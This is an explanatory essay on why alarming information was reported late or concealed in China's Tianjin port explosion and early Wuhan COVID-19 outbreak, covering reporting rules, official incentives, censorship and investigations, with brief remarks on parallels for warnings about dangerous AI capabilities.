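# Information failures in China's responses to the Tianjin explosion, COVID-19 and the Zhengzhou floods, and what they predict about AI warnings

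## How disasters are meant to be reported in China

In China, information about accidents, epidemics and natural disasters is meant to pass from the people who first learn of them, often workers, doctors or villagers, up through several levels of government. Alarming information known to officials or companies reached the people who could act on it late, incomplete or not at all in three disasters: the explosion at the port of Tianjin in 2015, the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan in the winter of 2019 to 2020, and the floods in Zhengzhou in 2021. The same problem could arise with artificial intelligence, where the alarming information may be a test result, known to a few engineers, that points to a dangerous capability before anyone has been harmed.

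China has five levels of government: the centre, the province, the city, the county and the township. The State Council, the country's cabinet, is at the top. At every level a Communist Party committee leads the government, and the committee's secretary outranks the mayor or governor.

### The chain and its deadlines

The most exact rules are for accidents at work, and are set out in the State Council's 2007 *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (*生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*). Whoever is at the scene must tell the head of the enterprise at once. The head then has one hour to tell the safety regulator of the county or a higher government. Each regulator has two hours to tell the next one up, and must inform the government at its own level at the same time. If the head and the county, city and provincial regulators all use their full time, the news can lawfully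 reach Beijing seven hours after the head hears of the accident, which may be well after it happened.

Local rules follow the same scheme. The Zhengzhou Municipal Government's *郑州市生产安全事故报告和调查处理办法* (2018) gives county and city regulators two hours each to pass a report up. It uses the duty log or telephone record to establish when a report was made, so there is a record if the call was late. The national regulation also allows people to bypass the usual reporting chain. In an emergency, workers can report directly to the county regulator, and a regulator can skip a level when necessary.

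How far a report must go depends on the accident's grade. An accident falls into a grade if it meets the threshold for any one of the three measures below (deaths, serious injuries or direct economic losses).

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct losses (yuan) | Report must reach | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | State Council | State Council |
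| Serious | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 to under 100 million | State Council | Province |
| Large | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 to under 50 million | Province | City |
| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million | City | County |

Local officials therefore have reason to care a good deal about the death count, because Beijing is told of an accident once ten people have died and sends investigators once 30 have. Enterprises and officials must also correct the toll if it changes within 30 days, or within seven days for fires and road accidents. A higher government can take over the investigation of an accident with fewer than 30 deaths if it considers the case important. When a fire on a cargo ship under maintenance in Qingdao killed 25 people in September 2026, the State Council set up its own investigation team. Xinhua's *China's State Council launches investigation into cargo ship fire in east China's*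 (2026) reported the decision without giving a reason.

This regulation does not cover floods and epidemics. They fall under the general law on emergencies, which has its own four grades. The current version, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), has counties appoint information reporters in villages and requires anyone who notices an emergency, or an abnormal sign that one may be coming, to report it immediately. That is looser than a limit such as "within two hours", which applies to accidents that have already happened. When there is only a sign of danger, local governments first judge whether something serious is likely, and they must tell the level above at once only if they think it is. This judgement gives officials who would rather not send bad news more room to avoid doing so than any deadline does.

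### Four kinds of reporting failure, and not knowing

The 2007 regulation forbids four failures but does not define them. The definitions are in the Ministry of Emergency Management's *生产安全事故罚款处罚规定* (2024), its rules on fines for accidents:

- Late reporting (*chibao*) is reporting after the legal deadline.
- Omission (*loubao*) is leaving out an accident, or a detail such as the number of dead, through negligence.
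- False reporting (*huangbao*) is deliberately misstating the facts, for instance the time, the cause or the casualties.
- Concealment (*manbao*) is hiding an accident past the deadline for reporting it. In its wider use, the word covers any deliberate withholding of information that the law requires someone to pass on.

The wording on false reporting and concealment predates all three disasters. It appears in *国家安全监管总局关于修改《〈生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例〉罚款处罚暂行规定》部分条款的决定* (2011), an order from the State Administration of Work Safety, the agency then in charge of workplace safety. False reporting and concealment can overlap. An official who reports a collapse but deliberately leaves out some of the dead has concealed those deaths and, under the rules on fines, has also made a false report.

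Two recent cases are clearer examples of concealment and false reporting. In Tumxuk, a city in Xinjiang, a worker fell from a scaffold in July 2021 and died twelve days later. The accident was concealed from regulators for more than four years, until the national ministry passed down a tip in March 2026, according to Tumxuk City's official investigation, *第三师图木舒克市工业园区电子产业标准厂房建设项目“7·18”一般高处坠落瞒报事故调查报告*. The false reporting followed a slope collapse that killed five people at an illegal phosphate mine in Huize county, Yunnan, in May 2026. Two heads of county departments agreed to move the time of the accident from 2:30 to 4:30 in the morning, although the police had taken an emergency call at 2:58, and the county government reported the false time to higher authorities. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) gives no motive, but a later accident time would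 make a late report look punctual.

All four failures differ from not knowing, which also occurred in the Huize case. A deputy township head had led 18 inspections that year before the accident, and none of them found the mine. The inspectors failed at oversight, but they had nothing to report. Harsher punishment for lying might have changed what the two department heads did at the county seat, but it would not have helped in the township, where somebody needed to look harder. Not knowing can also be convenient, because a manager who is never told about an accident cannot be late in reporting it.

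### Territorial management

Under territorial management, the local government where an emergency happens leads the response and reports it to higher levels of government. The National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007), in force during all three disasters, made this the system's main principle. China Daily's English text of the law, *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), puts the duty to respond on the county first.

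Lv, Luo and Duckett (2021), in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, explain that before the SARS coronavirus epidemic of 2003, the health authorities led the response to health emergencies, but managed badly once an emergency involved other parts of government. A mayor can coordinate all of these, so for health emergencies below the top level, the law let local governments decide how serious the emergency was and when to warn the public, while the national health ministry could only advise.

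The drawback is that the news passes through people with an interest in it. Every local department has two superiors, the leaders of its own city or county and the ministry line above it. According to Lv and colleagues, local leaders give binding orders and decide careers, while the ministry line gives non-binding guidance. Officials normally follow the local leader when the two conflict. This weakens the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), the national technical body for disease control. In practice, its local branches reported to local health commissions and governments, according to *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026).

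### Why the person who reports is also the person at risk

When local leaders report a disaster, they are also reporting on their own performance. The State Council's *国务院关于特大安全事故行政责任追究的规定* (2001) makes the heads of local governments answerable for very serious accidents in their area. It allows sanctions for dereliction and for "leadership responsibility", a phrase broad enough that a leader who did nothing obviously wrong could still be sanctioned. The 2024 version of the emergency law puts failure to prevent an emergency and failure to report it honestly in the same list of offences.

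Some simple arithmetic brings out the difficulty. Say that the accident itself will cost an official a sanction of size *A*, and that concealment, if it comes to light, adds a further sanction *C*. Honest reporting costs *A*. Concealment costs *p*(*A* + *C*), where *p* is the chance of discovery. Concealment is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* < *A* / (*A* + *C*).

If the two sanctions are equal, hiding the accident carries a lower expected sanction than reporting it as long as the chance of discovery is below one half. This leaves out conscience and the possibility that early help might save lives, which would also lower *A*. Still, it explains why a seemingly severe penalty for concealment can fail to deter it.

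The law sets specific fines for companies. Under the 2007 regulation, the fine was 2 to 5 million yuan for causing an accident of the top grade and 1 to 5 million for concealing an accident. The ministry's 2024 rules set 10 to 20 million for causing a top-grade accident and 2.5 to 5 million for hiding it. At the midpoints of the 2024 ranges, a company that considered only the fines would expect to gain by hiding the accident unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 80 per cent. However, an accident that kills 30 people is hard to hide, and hiding one can be a crime.

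Stability maintenance, the political duty to prevent public alarm and unrest, gives officials another reason to stay silent. Lv and colleagues call social stability and economic growth the two targets that matter most for a local leader's career, with stability the more important because a street protest can end that career. A mayor who is blameless for a flood or a virus can still suffer if the news causes panic. Unlike the fear of sanctions, which mostly discourages reports to superiors, stability maintenance discourages warnings to the public, even from officials who have told their superiors everything.

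The political scientist Lauri Paltemaa goes further in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), arguing that Chinese leaders regard disasters as a threat to the regime's own security and use crisis communication mainly to manage opinion. Paltemaa therefore calls hiding the real casualty figures "typical", but cites no count of cases. State media carried the Huize story, so the testimony's claim that Chinese disaster coverage never examines the authorities critically is too strong. But the officials exposed in that story ran departments in a single county, and the exposure came more than four months after the deaths.

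### A system to bypass local officials

Local governments hid outbreaks early in the SARS epidemic, so on 1 January 2004 the central government launched the direct reporting system, through which hospitals report infectious diseases online to a national database run by China CDC. Disease reports had previously moved up level by level every month. Now, when a hospital's public health office makes an entry (doctors have no access), the system automatically alerts the county's disease-control centre, and the national authorities can see the entry in real time. However, China CDC had no power to make hospitals use the system, and the rule that they enter unknown infectious diseases within two hours was a technical standard without the force of law, which mattered in Wuhan in December 2019.

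### What a State Council investigation is

Much of what outsiders know about the worst Chinese disasters comes from investigations by the State Council. For the most serious grade of accident, the State Council or a ministry it authorises forms a team from government departments, safety regulators, the police, the supervisory authorities that discipline officials, and the official trade union. The team must also invite prosecutors, and it can hire experts. It establishes the causes and losses, decides who was responsible and proposes punishments. It must report within 60 days, which can be extended by up to 60 more. Unlike journalists and foreign scholars, it can require anyone to hand over documents and answer questions.

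The State Council also investigates some natural disasters, and its teams can include the government of the affected area. The 2007 regulation bars anyone with a direct stake in an accident from the investigation team. Yet the Chongqing government is on the team investigating a mountain collapse that killed at least 51 people there in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council launches investigation into Chongqing mountain collapse* (2026). Part of that team's task is to examine the response to the disaster. Xinhua's *State Council establishes special team to investigate deadly south China reservoir breach* (2026) reports that the team investigating a dam breach that killed 26 people in Guangxi includes the regional government. In other cases the central government only supervises. After a tunnel fire in Fujian killed 26 people in December 2026, the office of the State Council's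 work safety commission said it would oversee the investigation, according to Xinhua's *State Council to oversee probe into east China's deadly tunnel fire* (2026).

None of these teams is independent in the way a court or parliamentary inquiry can be. For an accident of the top grade, the State Council or a ministry it authorises organises the team, and the State Council names its leader, receives its report and approves the findings. Members must keep the inquiry secret and may release nothing without the leader's permission. Caixin's *China Pushes Local Officials to Stop Hiding Accident Reports* (2026) reports an emergency ministry official as saying that national-level reports routinely appear in full, while local authorities often withhold theirs. A published report is therefore good evidence about enterprises and local officials, whom the investigators can question and have no need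 to protect, but much weaker evidence about the top of government. A team can criticise a ministry if the State Council accepts the criticism, but the regulation does not provide for anyone to investigate what the State Council itself knew.

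## Tianjin, 2015: the chemicals that regulators and firefighters did not know about

Tianjin is a city of about 15 million people, half an hour from Beijing by high-speed train, with one of the largest ports in the world. At 22:51 on 12 August 2015, a fire started there in a storage yard for dangerous goods run by Ruihai International Logistics, a private company with 72 employees. Two explosions followed at 23:34, half a minute apart. The disaster killed 165 people, left eight missing and put 798 in hospital. The dead included 99 firefighters and 11 police officers.

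The fullest account is the State Council's *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告*, published in February 2016. Its investigators traced the fire to nitrocellulose, a flammable, cotton-like substance that producers keep damp with water or alcohol. Ruihai's loaders had handled such cargo roughly, tipping drums off forklifts and rolling them along the ground, and some packaging had split. The temperature reached 36°C that day, enough to heat the inside of a closed container above 65°C. The alcohol evaporated, and the dry nitrocellulose heated itself until it caught fire. The flames spread to other containers, some of them full of ammonium nitrate, which is stable at ordinary temperatures but can explode above 400°C. The second explosion had the force of about 430 tonnes of TNT and left a crater 97 metres across.

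Port rules required containers of ammonium nitrate to go straight onto a ship or out of the port, with no storage, but Ruihai was storing 800 tonnes of it. The firefighters who came to put out the fire did not know it was there.

### What Ruihai did not report

When the fire began, the site held 11,384 tonnes of 111 kinds of dangerous goods. It held far more of some of them than it was designed to.

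| Substance | Tonnes on site | Compared with the design limit |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium nitrate | 1,342.8 | 53.7 times |
| Ammonium nitrate | 800 | Rules forbade any storage in the port |
| Sodium cyanide | 680.5 | 42.5 times |
| Sodium sulphide | 484 | 19.4 times |

The limit for potassium nitrate works out to 25 tonnes, roughly one container load. Ruihai was also moving about 60,000 tonnes of goods a month, more than 14 times what the authorities had approved.

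Chinese law requires a business that stores highly toxic chemicals, or enough of any dangerous chemical to count as a "major hazard source", to register the amounts, the location and the people in charge with the port authority and the police. Ruihai never assessed or registered its hazards. Registration was due long before the accident and could have made firefighters aware of the dangerous chemicals at the yard.

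It is less clear whether Ruihai's silence was concealment in the strict sense, which requires intent. The investigators found that the company's heads, managers and loaders did not know the kinds, amounts or properties of the goods in the part of the site where the fire began. Ruihai had no total to hide, because nobody there had added up its hazards. But it had the information in pieces, because it sent customs an electronic notice when export cargo arrived. Adding up the pieces would have shown that the business was illegal.

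The company also had unlicensed work to hide. It began handling dangerous goods in May 2013 but did not obtain the two licences it needed until 23 June 2015, seven weeks before the explosions. It worked under written approvals from the port regulator for part of that time, but for eleven months in total, from January to April 2014 and from October 2014 to June 2015, it had neither approval nor licence.

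Two men controlled Ruihai: Yu Xuewei, a former executive of the state chemicals group Sinochem, and Dong Shexuan, whose father had been chief of the port police. *Preventing the Preventable*, a Harvard teaching case (McGarry, Balsari and colleagues, 2017), reports that Yu held his shares in a cousin's name and Dong in a friend's. It also quotes Yu's explanation that working without a licence had not seemed a problem because many other companies did the same. The explanation was self-serving, but the official investigation gives it some support. Ammonium nitrate had long been piling up in the port in breach of the rules, and the port's state-owned operator, Tianjin Port Group, had not stopped it.

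### How others helped

*Case study of the Tianjin accident*, an independent analysis hosted by the European Commission's research centre, lists five sets of rules that applied to the site: business licences, urban planning, safety and environmental assessment, the handling of dangerous goods, and fire control. Each depended on someone outside Ruihai inspecting the site and honestly recording what was there.

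Yu bribed two port officials with money, shopping cards, meals and rounds of golf. A court later valued the bribes at 157,500 yuan, according to FreightWaves' *China sentences 49 to prison in Tianjin explosion cases*. One of the officials, a deputy head of the port regulator, issued Ruihai five approvals of a kind no other company ever received. This regulator, at least, knew enough to act, because it knew that Ruihai lacked the safety and environmental clearances when it approved the company's business. It then did not publish the approvals, though the law required it to, which left other agencies and the public uninformed.

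Ruihai's site was zoned for ordinary logistics, so a dangerous goods store could not lawfully stand there. A clerk at a subsidiary of Tianjin Port Group, which was handling Ruihai's application for a planning permit, changed "dangerous goods store" to "warehouse" on the form but left the old label on the attached site plan. Staff in the port group's planning department noticed the mismatch but passed the application anyway. The district planning bureau then issued a permit for "Warehouse 1" and "Warehouse 2", even though the plan issued with it showed "Dangerous Goods Store 1" and "Dangerous Goods Store 2".

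National standards required at least 1,000 metres between a sizeable store of dangerous chemicals and public buildings, main roads or railways. Xinhua measured about 560 metres from the site to the nearest housing estate and about 630 metres to a light-rail station. The estate's developer, Vanke, had bought its land in 2010, when the neighbouring yard held ordinary goods, and said nobody had told it about the change. *Chinese Media Investigate Deadly Explosion in Tianjin*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that the environmental review recorded unanimous public support, based on 128 returned questionnaires, but that residents told reporters no one had consulted them. The official investigation later confirmed that Ruihai had submitted false public opinions and that the reviewers had not checked them.

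Ruihai chose and paid the firm that assessed its safety, and AI companies can have the same relationship with their outside evaluators. One firm turned the job down because the site was too close to housing. Tang (2015) reports in *Not all blast neighborhoods listed in safety check* that Yu found another, Zhongbin Haisheng. This firm assessed the site both before and after construction, although the rules barred a single firm from doing both. A report from August 2014 credited Ruihai with a "rather sound safety management system", according to Li (2015) in *Chinese safety inspectors gave Tianjin blasts warehouse 'the all-clear'*. Li also reports that the assessor was one of only two licensed in Tianjin and had close government connections.

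The 161-page final assessment, from February 2015, listed only one housing compound, 970 metres away, and left out several that were nearer. It also recorded 19 safety faults, including that Ruihai was storing kinds of chemicals outside its approved list, and then declared all 19 solved. The assessors therefore knew much of what was wrong. The State Council's investigators concluded that the assessors had deliberately hidden the key failings. This is the clearest case of concealment in the affair. The public could not read the assessment until after the explosions.

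A review by independent experts should have caught a false assessment. A centre attached to a research institute of the Ministry of Transport organised that review, but its staff lobbied the experts and replaced some of them to get the project through. A surveying firm was supposed to measure the half-finished buildings, but it never went to the site and later worked backwards from the finished buildings to get its figures. The Tianjin Chemical Design Institute had drawn up plans that put ammonium nitrate and sodium cyanide in the open air among loaded containers. After the explosions, its staff altered the original drawings with the agreement of the institute's head and chief engineer. They can hardly have been trying to help Ruihai by then, and were most likely protecting themselves.

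### What government offices already had on file

The investigators compiled a list of what had been on the site from three government computer systems: the city's system for dangerous goods in the port, the maritime authority's online cargo declarations, and the customs clearance database. Witnesses and manufacturers helped to complete the list.

The fire began in a fenced yard under customs supervision, where export containers waited for clearance. To establish what was in the yard, the investigators relied mainly on customs data as of 16:00 on 12 August, almost seven hours before the fire. They listed 72 substances, including 360 tonnes of sodium cyanide and several materials that give off flammable gas when wet. Most of what a fire commander would have wanted to know was on a government computer that evening, but no fire brigade could see it.

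The figure for ammonium nitrate, however, came from police interviews, so customs data alone apparently could not establish how much was there. A firefighter with full access to the database would have learned that the yard was extremely dangerous, but perhaps not that it held 800 tonnes of the substance that was about to explode.

The investigators blamed the lack of a national information platform for dangerous chemicals, which left departments unable to share their information. That explains quite well why the firefighters did not know about the chemicals, but it explains the port regulator's behaviour much less well, since its officials had taken bribes and already knew that Ruihai was breaking the rules. Besides failing to share information, customs let Ruihai submit cargo notices before the yard was properly registered and kept accepting them during the months when Ruihai had no licence.

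Other offices simply did not look:

- The port's fire inspectors visited Ruihai several times but never entered the customs yard, and so did not find that containers were blocking the fire lanes. Responsibility for safety inside the fence was unclear.
- The district work safety office knew that Ruihai stored dangerous chemicals but supervised it as an ordinary trading business, and did not inspect it.
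- Inspectors from a local safety station found the chemicals and did not ask to see a licence. Several of the station's managers also held posts at a logistics company in the port.
- Customs officers failed to get broken surveillance cameras in the yard repaired promptly.

A week before the explosions, Ruihai passed a special safety inspection held ahead of a military parade in Beijing, according to Scientific American's *Firm in China Chemical Blast Skirted Safety Rules*.

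In 2010, Shao Chaofeng and Sun Xiaorong, two researchers at Nankai University in Tianjin, published a model that gave a high probability of an environmental accident in the area in 2015 unless the authorities took strong measures. In 2013, according to McGarry and colleagues, the two mapped the zones most at risk from chemical storage and transport, one of which was very near the land where Ruihai was building. The forecast was strikingly good, though part of that must be luck, and it concerned a district rather than a company. It gave officials a reason to inspect the port's chemical yards more closely, but they could not have learned from it what was in Ruihai's.

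### The first crew

The port had its own fire service, which was part of the port police. Its fourth brigade was across the road from Ruihai and reached the fire at 22:56, four minutes after the alarm. The commander saw a stack of containers burning fiercely and more containers blocking the lane, so the engines could not get close. He asked the Ruihai staff there what was burning, but none of them knew.

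The crew tried to get a crane to clear the lane but failed. They sprayed water on the neighbouring stacks to cool them. When the heat became too great, the commander ordered everyone out of the customs yard, and they kept spraying from outside. Meanwhile, the city fire service, a separate organisation, was sending its own engines, and its control room staff called the port's control room three times to ask about the fire. In all, 200 firefighters and 36 engines went to the scene before the first explosion. The firefighters also evacuated more than 100 people from Ruihai and nearby businesses.

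Firefighter Zhai Lei and two colleagues were in their engine, about to leave, when the first blast blew in the windscreen. Zhai said a commander had explicitly ordered them to withdraw from the area, according to Caixin's *Tianjin Blast Probe Too Late for Firefighters* (2015). The second blast came half a minute after the first and destroyed every building within 150 metres. One of the three firefighters, aged 20, died.

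Much of the early discussion of the explosions was about the firefighters' use of water. TribLive's *China censors details of explosion* reports that one firefighter told the newspaper Southern Weekend that nobody had warned his brigade against using it, and Scientific American attributed the explosions to the attempts to put the fire out with water. The official report does not support this explanation and attributes the explosions to heat. In tests, burning nitrocellulose passed 1,000°C within half an hour, far above the temperature at which ammonium nitrate explodes. If that is right, the yard would probably still have blown up even if the crews had known about the chemicals and used foam or sand instead.

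The list would have mattered more for deciding where people should stand. A commander who knew about the ammonium nitrate would have had good reason to pull everyone well back and empty the surrounding buildings, and had 38 minutes to do it. The investigators concluded cautiously that the fire services' ignorance of the chemicals had made some of the early measures poorly targeted and less effective. They stated more firmly that Ruihai's failure to warn neighbouring businesses once the fire had started had increased the casualties.

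The port brigade was partly responsible for not knowing about the chemicals. Scientific American reported that fire crews hired by companies, unlike the public fire service, had no power to make businesses share information about hazardous goods. But the port fire service had approved Ruihai's fire-safety design and inspected its premises, which gave it other chances to find out. The men who died had little say in any of this, and many were contract workers of 18 or 19, some on their first mission.

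### Six days without a list

Nobody could hide the explosions, because residents were posting pictures of the fire online before the first blast and a State Council team was on its way in the early hours of the morning. The danger now came from the chemicals still on the ground, and rescuers, residents and the families of the missing needed a list of what was there.

At the first press conference, on 13 August, officials declined to say what the containers had held, according to DW's *Lack of answers after Tianjin blasts* (2015). The next day Gao Huaiyou, a deputy head of the city's work safety bureau, gave three reasons for having no accurate list: the yard was a transit depot whose contents kept changing, the blast had wrecked the company's offices and records, and its managers' accounts did not agree. In Xinhua's English version, *Chemicals at blasted warehouse not yet determined* (2015),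 Gao cites "major discrepancies" between the accounts of the company's management and of customs. The authorities therefore had customs figures within two days and chose not to release them while the two versions conflicted. Their caution was reasonable, but they could have published the list as provisional. Gao helped lead an agency that was itself under investigation for its part in the disaster, and prosecutors ordered his arrest on 10 September.

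On 16 August, an army officer gave the first official confirmation that there were hundreds of tonnes of cyanide at the site, according to DW's *Deadly cyanide at Tianjin blast site* (2015). A deputy mayor, He Shushan, first described the contents in any detail on 19 August. Xinhua (2015) reported about 40 substances, with some 1,300 tonnes of oxidising chemicals, 500 of flammable materials and 700 of highly toxic ones. The final report lists 111 substances, with more than 2,100 tonnes of potassium nitrate and ammonium nitrate alone. The cyanide figure was about right. Investigators were still collecting data on 2 September, so the gap looks more like incomplete knowledge than false reporting.

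According to South China Morning Post's *'Forgotten' heroes*, the official number of firefighters killed covered only crews under the Ministry of Public Security and left out the port's own crews. The later figures support this. Officials announced 21 dead firefighters on 15 August, according to Associated Press' *Anger over missing firefighters boils over as China port death toll reaches* (2015), but the final toll was 24 from the public fire service and 75 from the port's, with five more port firefighters missing. Also on 15 August, relatives of missing port firefighters tried to force their way into a press conference because they could find nothing about their sons and husbands in the official notices. When asked about the port crews, the head of the city's fire service said they were not under his management.

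That answer was true but did not help the families. Reporters asked for someone from the port to attend, and the organisers ignored them. By 17 August, however, the city had acknowledged 23 port firefighters among the identified dead and 56 among the missing, according to ChinaFile's *Official Stonewalling Tianjin Explosions Sparks Outcry*, a translated Caixin report. The total of 79 is one short of the final 80. For several days, when the public was asking most insistently, the city said nothing about most of the firefighters who had died, but it did include them in the toll. It is unclear from the evidence whether officials were hiding these deaths or counting only their own men.

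### What journalists found and censors removed

Chinese reporters provided much of the early explanation of what had happened. Caixin, a business magazine, used company registration records to identify Ruihai's directors within a day. Netease, an internet company, established within 17 hours that the site was less than a kilometre from three residential complexes. On 14 August Caixin reported that the first crews at the fire were contract workers. The next day the Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangzhou newspaper, reported that the environmental assessment had allowed for at most ten tonnes of sodium cyanide, while estimates of the actual amount ran to 700. On 16 August the army confirmed that there were hundreds of tonnes. That same day the magazine Caijing revealed that a hidden shareholder was the son of the port's former police chief. China Media Project (2015), a Hong Kong research group,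 set out this sequence, and the State Council's report later confirmed the main points.

Much of this came from records open to anyone who knew where to look, such as company registers, notices from environmental reviews and satellite maps. The yard's existence was therefore public, but the safety assessment and the quantity of chemicals were secret.

Meanwhile, censors restricted coverage. Some newsrooms received directives on 13 August, and explicit orders to withdraw reporters from Tianjin and use only authorised information followed on 17 August. The city banned editors and journalists from sharing news of the explosions on social media, according to ChinaFile's *4 Questions Chinese Want Answered After Deadly Tianjin Blast* (2015). State television and the local station cut their live broadcasts of press conferences whenever questions began. The Beijing News published an early article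 on why so many rescuers were missing, but it disappeared, as did a Southern Weekend story about firefighters who had no warning of the chemicals.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, closed 18 websites and suspended 32 (Shine, *Websites punished for spreading rumors about Tianjin blasts*). It also acted against some 360 social media accounts (Cao, 2015, *Social media penalized for rumors*). Some of the rumours were plainly false, including claims that looters had ransacked shopping malls and that at least 1,000 people had died. But they spread while officials were withholding facts that might have countered them. Reporters Without Borders accused the CAC of promoting tales of heroic firefighters while hiding matters of public concern (*Authorities suppress “right to know” about Tianjin explosions*, 2015).

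Even so, a lot of damaging reporting got past the controls. The Beijing News alone ran 43 full pages on the disaster in a week, and several of the most damaging reports were still online on 20 August. China Media Project offers three explanations. Tianjin is close to Beijing, where many journalists work, and they arrived before anyone could stop them. Premier Li Keqiang publicly called for open and transparent information, which he had not done after two other disasters that year. And the journalists' questions about responsibility suited the senior leadership. The third may matter most. The journalists' findings implicated a private company and local officials, whom the central government was itself preparing to punish. Reporters would probably have had less freedom if their findings had implicated the central government.

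### Punishments

In November 2016 courts convicted 49 people (DW, *Nearly 50 convicted for Tianjin disaster*, 2016). Yu received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which courts often commute to life imprisonment, and five other Ruihai executives and employees got between 15 years and life. The court also sentenced staff of the company that had supplied Ruihai with what WSHU (2016), an American public radio station, called "counterfeit safety evaluations", an unusually severe punishment for professional assessors.

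The investigators recommended action against another 123 people. They proposed formal penalties for 74, including five officials of provincial or ministerial rank, and a reprimand or warning talk for 48. The remaining person had died. Huang Xingguo, Tianjin's mayor and acting party secretary, who led the emergency response, is not on the list. The investigators instead recommended public criticism of the city's party committee and government as institutions, and told both to submit a self-criticism to Beijing. The Tianjin government had a seat on the investigation team, though having a seat did not protect every official. The Ministry of Transport also had one, and one of its vice-ministers received a serious demerit.

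The investigators devoted only two short passages to public information in a report of more than a hundred pages. They found that the city had not been timely or effective enough in releasing information and responding to public opinion, and that for a time it had handled announcements badly. None of the stated grounds for disciplining individuals concerns the press conferences. Deputy mayor He, who took a week to describe the chemicals, received a serious demerit for poor supervision of work safety. The report does not discuss censorship. It counts the absence of major social unrest among the successes of the response, and recommends that local governments include guiding public opinion and maintaining stability in their emergency plans. The report shows officials that safety failures can end a career, but gives them little reason to fear punishment for telling the public too little afterwards.

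Greenpeace's *China releases Tianjin report, but questions are left unanswered* (2016) noted that the government had published the report two days before the lunar new year, China's biggest holiday. Greenpeace did not dispute the findings, but complained that a system spread over eight ministries was "desperately lacking in transparency". It mainly proposed enforcing safety data sheets, which set out what a chemical product contains, how to handle it and what to do in an emergency. Greenpeace believed that the sheets could have saved dozens of firefighters. But they would have helped the crews only if somebody at the gate had known which substances were inside, and at Ruihai nobody did. An up-to-date inventory that the fire brigade could open from its own station would have helped more that night.

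## Wuhan, December 2019: why the reporting system did not alert Beijing

The direct reporting system gave Chinese health officials a shared database they could open from their own desks, which the Tianjin firefighters had lacked. In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan, a city of 11 million people in Hubei province, were treating patients with unexplained pneumonia but did not enter the cases in the database. The disease was COVID-19, caused by a new coronavirus related to the one that causes SARS. The head of China CDC learned of the outbreak from social media on the night of 30 December. By then, several hospitals, the city and provincial health commissions and at least one laboratory knew a good deal about it.

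### The first patients

The first patient in the official record fell ill on 8 December, according to *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), a timeline adapted from a book by the political scientist Dali Yang. Nobody recognised the illness as new at the time, and officials worked out the date afterwards. Other patients went to various hospitals over the following weeks. In an interview translated by China Digital Times, Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, recalled one who arrived on 16 December with an unexplained high fever. Pneumonia is common in winter, and each hospital saw only its own few cases. Doctors' ignorance of the new disease is enough to explain why they did not report it during these weeks.

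On 27 December, Vision Medicals, a genomics company in southern China, identified a new coronavirus in lung fluid that doctors had sent it some days earlier from a 65-year-old market worker. The virus was roughly similar to the SARS virus, according to The Japan Times (2020), and two more commercial laboratories soon reached the same conclusion. None of the three went public, but Vision Medicals sent its data to the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences in Beijing and sent an executive to warn Wuhan's health commission. Evidence of the virus may therefore have reached a national institution before anyone told China CDC. Swaine (2020), in *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, found it unclear whether the academy did anything with the data.

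Meanwhile Zhang Jixian, head of respiratory medicine at another Wuhan hospital, had noticed abnormal lung scans from a couple and their son. On 27 December she reported the three cases to her hospital, which told the district disease-control centre. The city's centre arranged to interview and test the patients the same day, according to the official findings that Xinhua (2020) published. Doctors at several other hospitals had also alerted their local centres by then. On 29 December Zhang's hospital reported four more patients, all from the Huanan Seafood Market, and informed both the city and the provincial health commissions. The city sent experts and moved the patients to its infectious-disease hospital that evening.

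Local reporting was therefore fairly quick once a doctor had become suspicious. Within about three days the news had passed from a ward to the provincial government's health officials, but it seems to have gone no further. Nautilus, however, reports that Wuhan's disease-control centre notified its national superiors on 29 December. If it did, the message did not reach the head of China CDC.

### Why hospitals did not enter the cases

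Since 2004 Chinese hospitals have had a special category for "pneumonia of unknown etiology", meaning of unknown cause. A patient belongs in it if he or she has:

- a fever above 38°C;
- pneumonia visible on a scan;
- a low or normal white-cell count, or a low count of one type of white cell, early in the illness;
- no improvement after three to five days of antimicrobial treatment.

A doctor tells a supervisor about a case, and the supervisor can tell the department's director. The director can then put the case to a committee of the hospital's experts, which decides whether to report it. The experts have twelve hours to reach a diagnosis, and if the cause is still unclear, they must report the case at once. *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (Liu, 2021) explains that more than five such cases in one area should automatically lead China CDC to send investigators.

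A pre-pandemic study, *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019), found that this procedure could fail even when nobody suppressed anything. The researchers monitored two hospitals in Anhui province for three months in 2016. Of 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections, 335 met the definition, and the hospitals entered none of them in the national system. Earlier studies had found that hospitals missed only 4 to 23 per cent of cases of ordinary notifiable diseases, which the law requires them to report. In 76 per cent of 307 interviews with the responsible doctors, the doctor had not known that the category existed. National training had stopped in 2008. More than half of the doctors at one hospital, which specialised in infectious diseases, did know about it, but that hospital entered none of its cases either.

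One of the 335 patients was nearly entered in the national system. The doctor, supervisor, director and expert committee all agreed that the case qualified, and the hospital told the local disease-control centre. But when influenza tests came back negative, nobody entered the case, even though the negative results made its cause less clear. Three years later, Wuhan's hospitals also told their local centres about cases without entering them in the national system.

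The definition was also too broad to use as written. Xiang and colleagues estimated that full compliance would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year. During an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in 2013, the authorities let doctors report without the committee's approval, and 1,118 cases came in within five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. Laboratories and investigators could not keep up, so the authorities required the committee's approval again. This was partly why reports in Wuhan needed a sign-off that could slow them.

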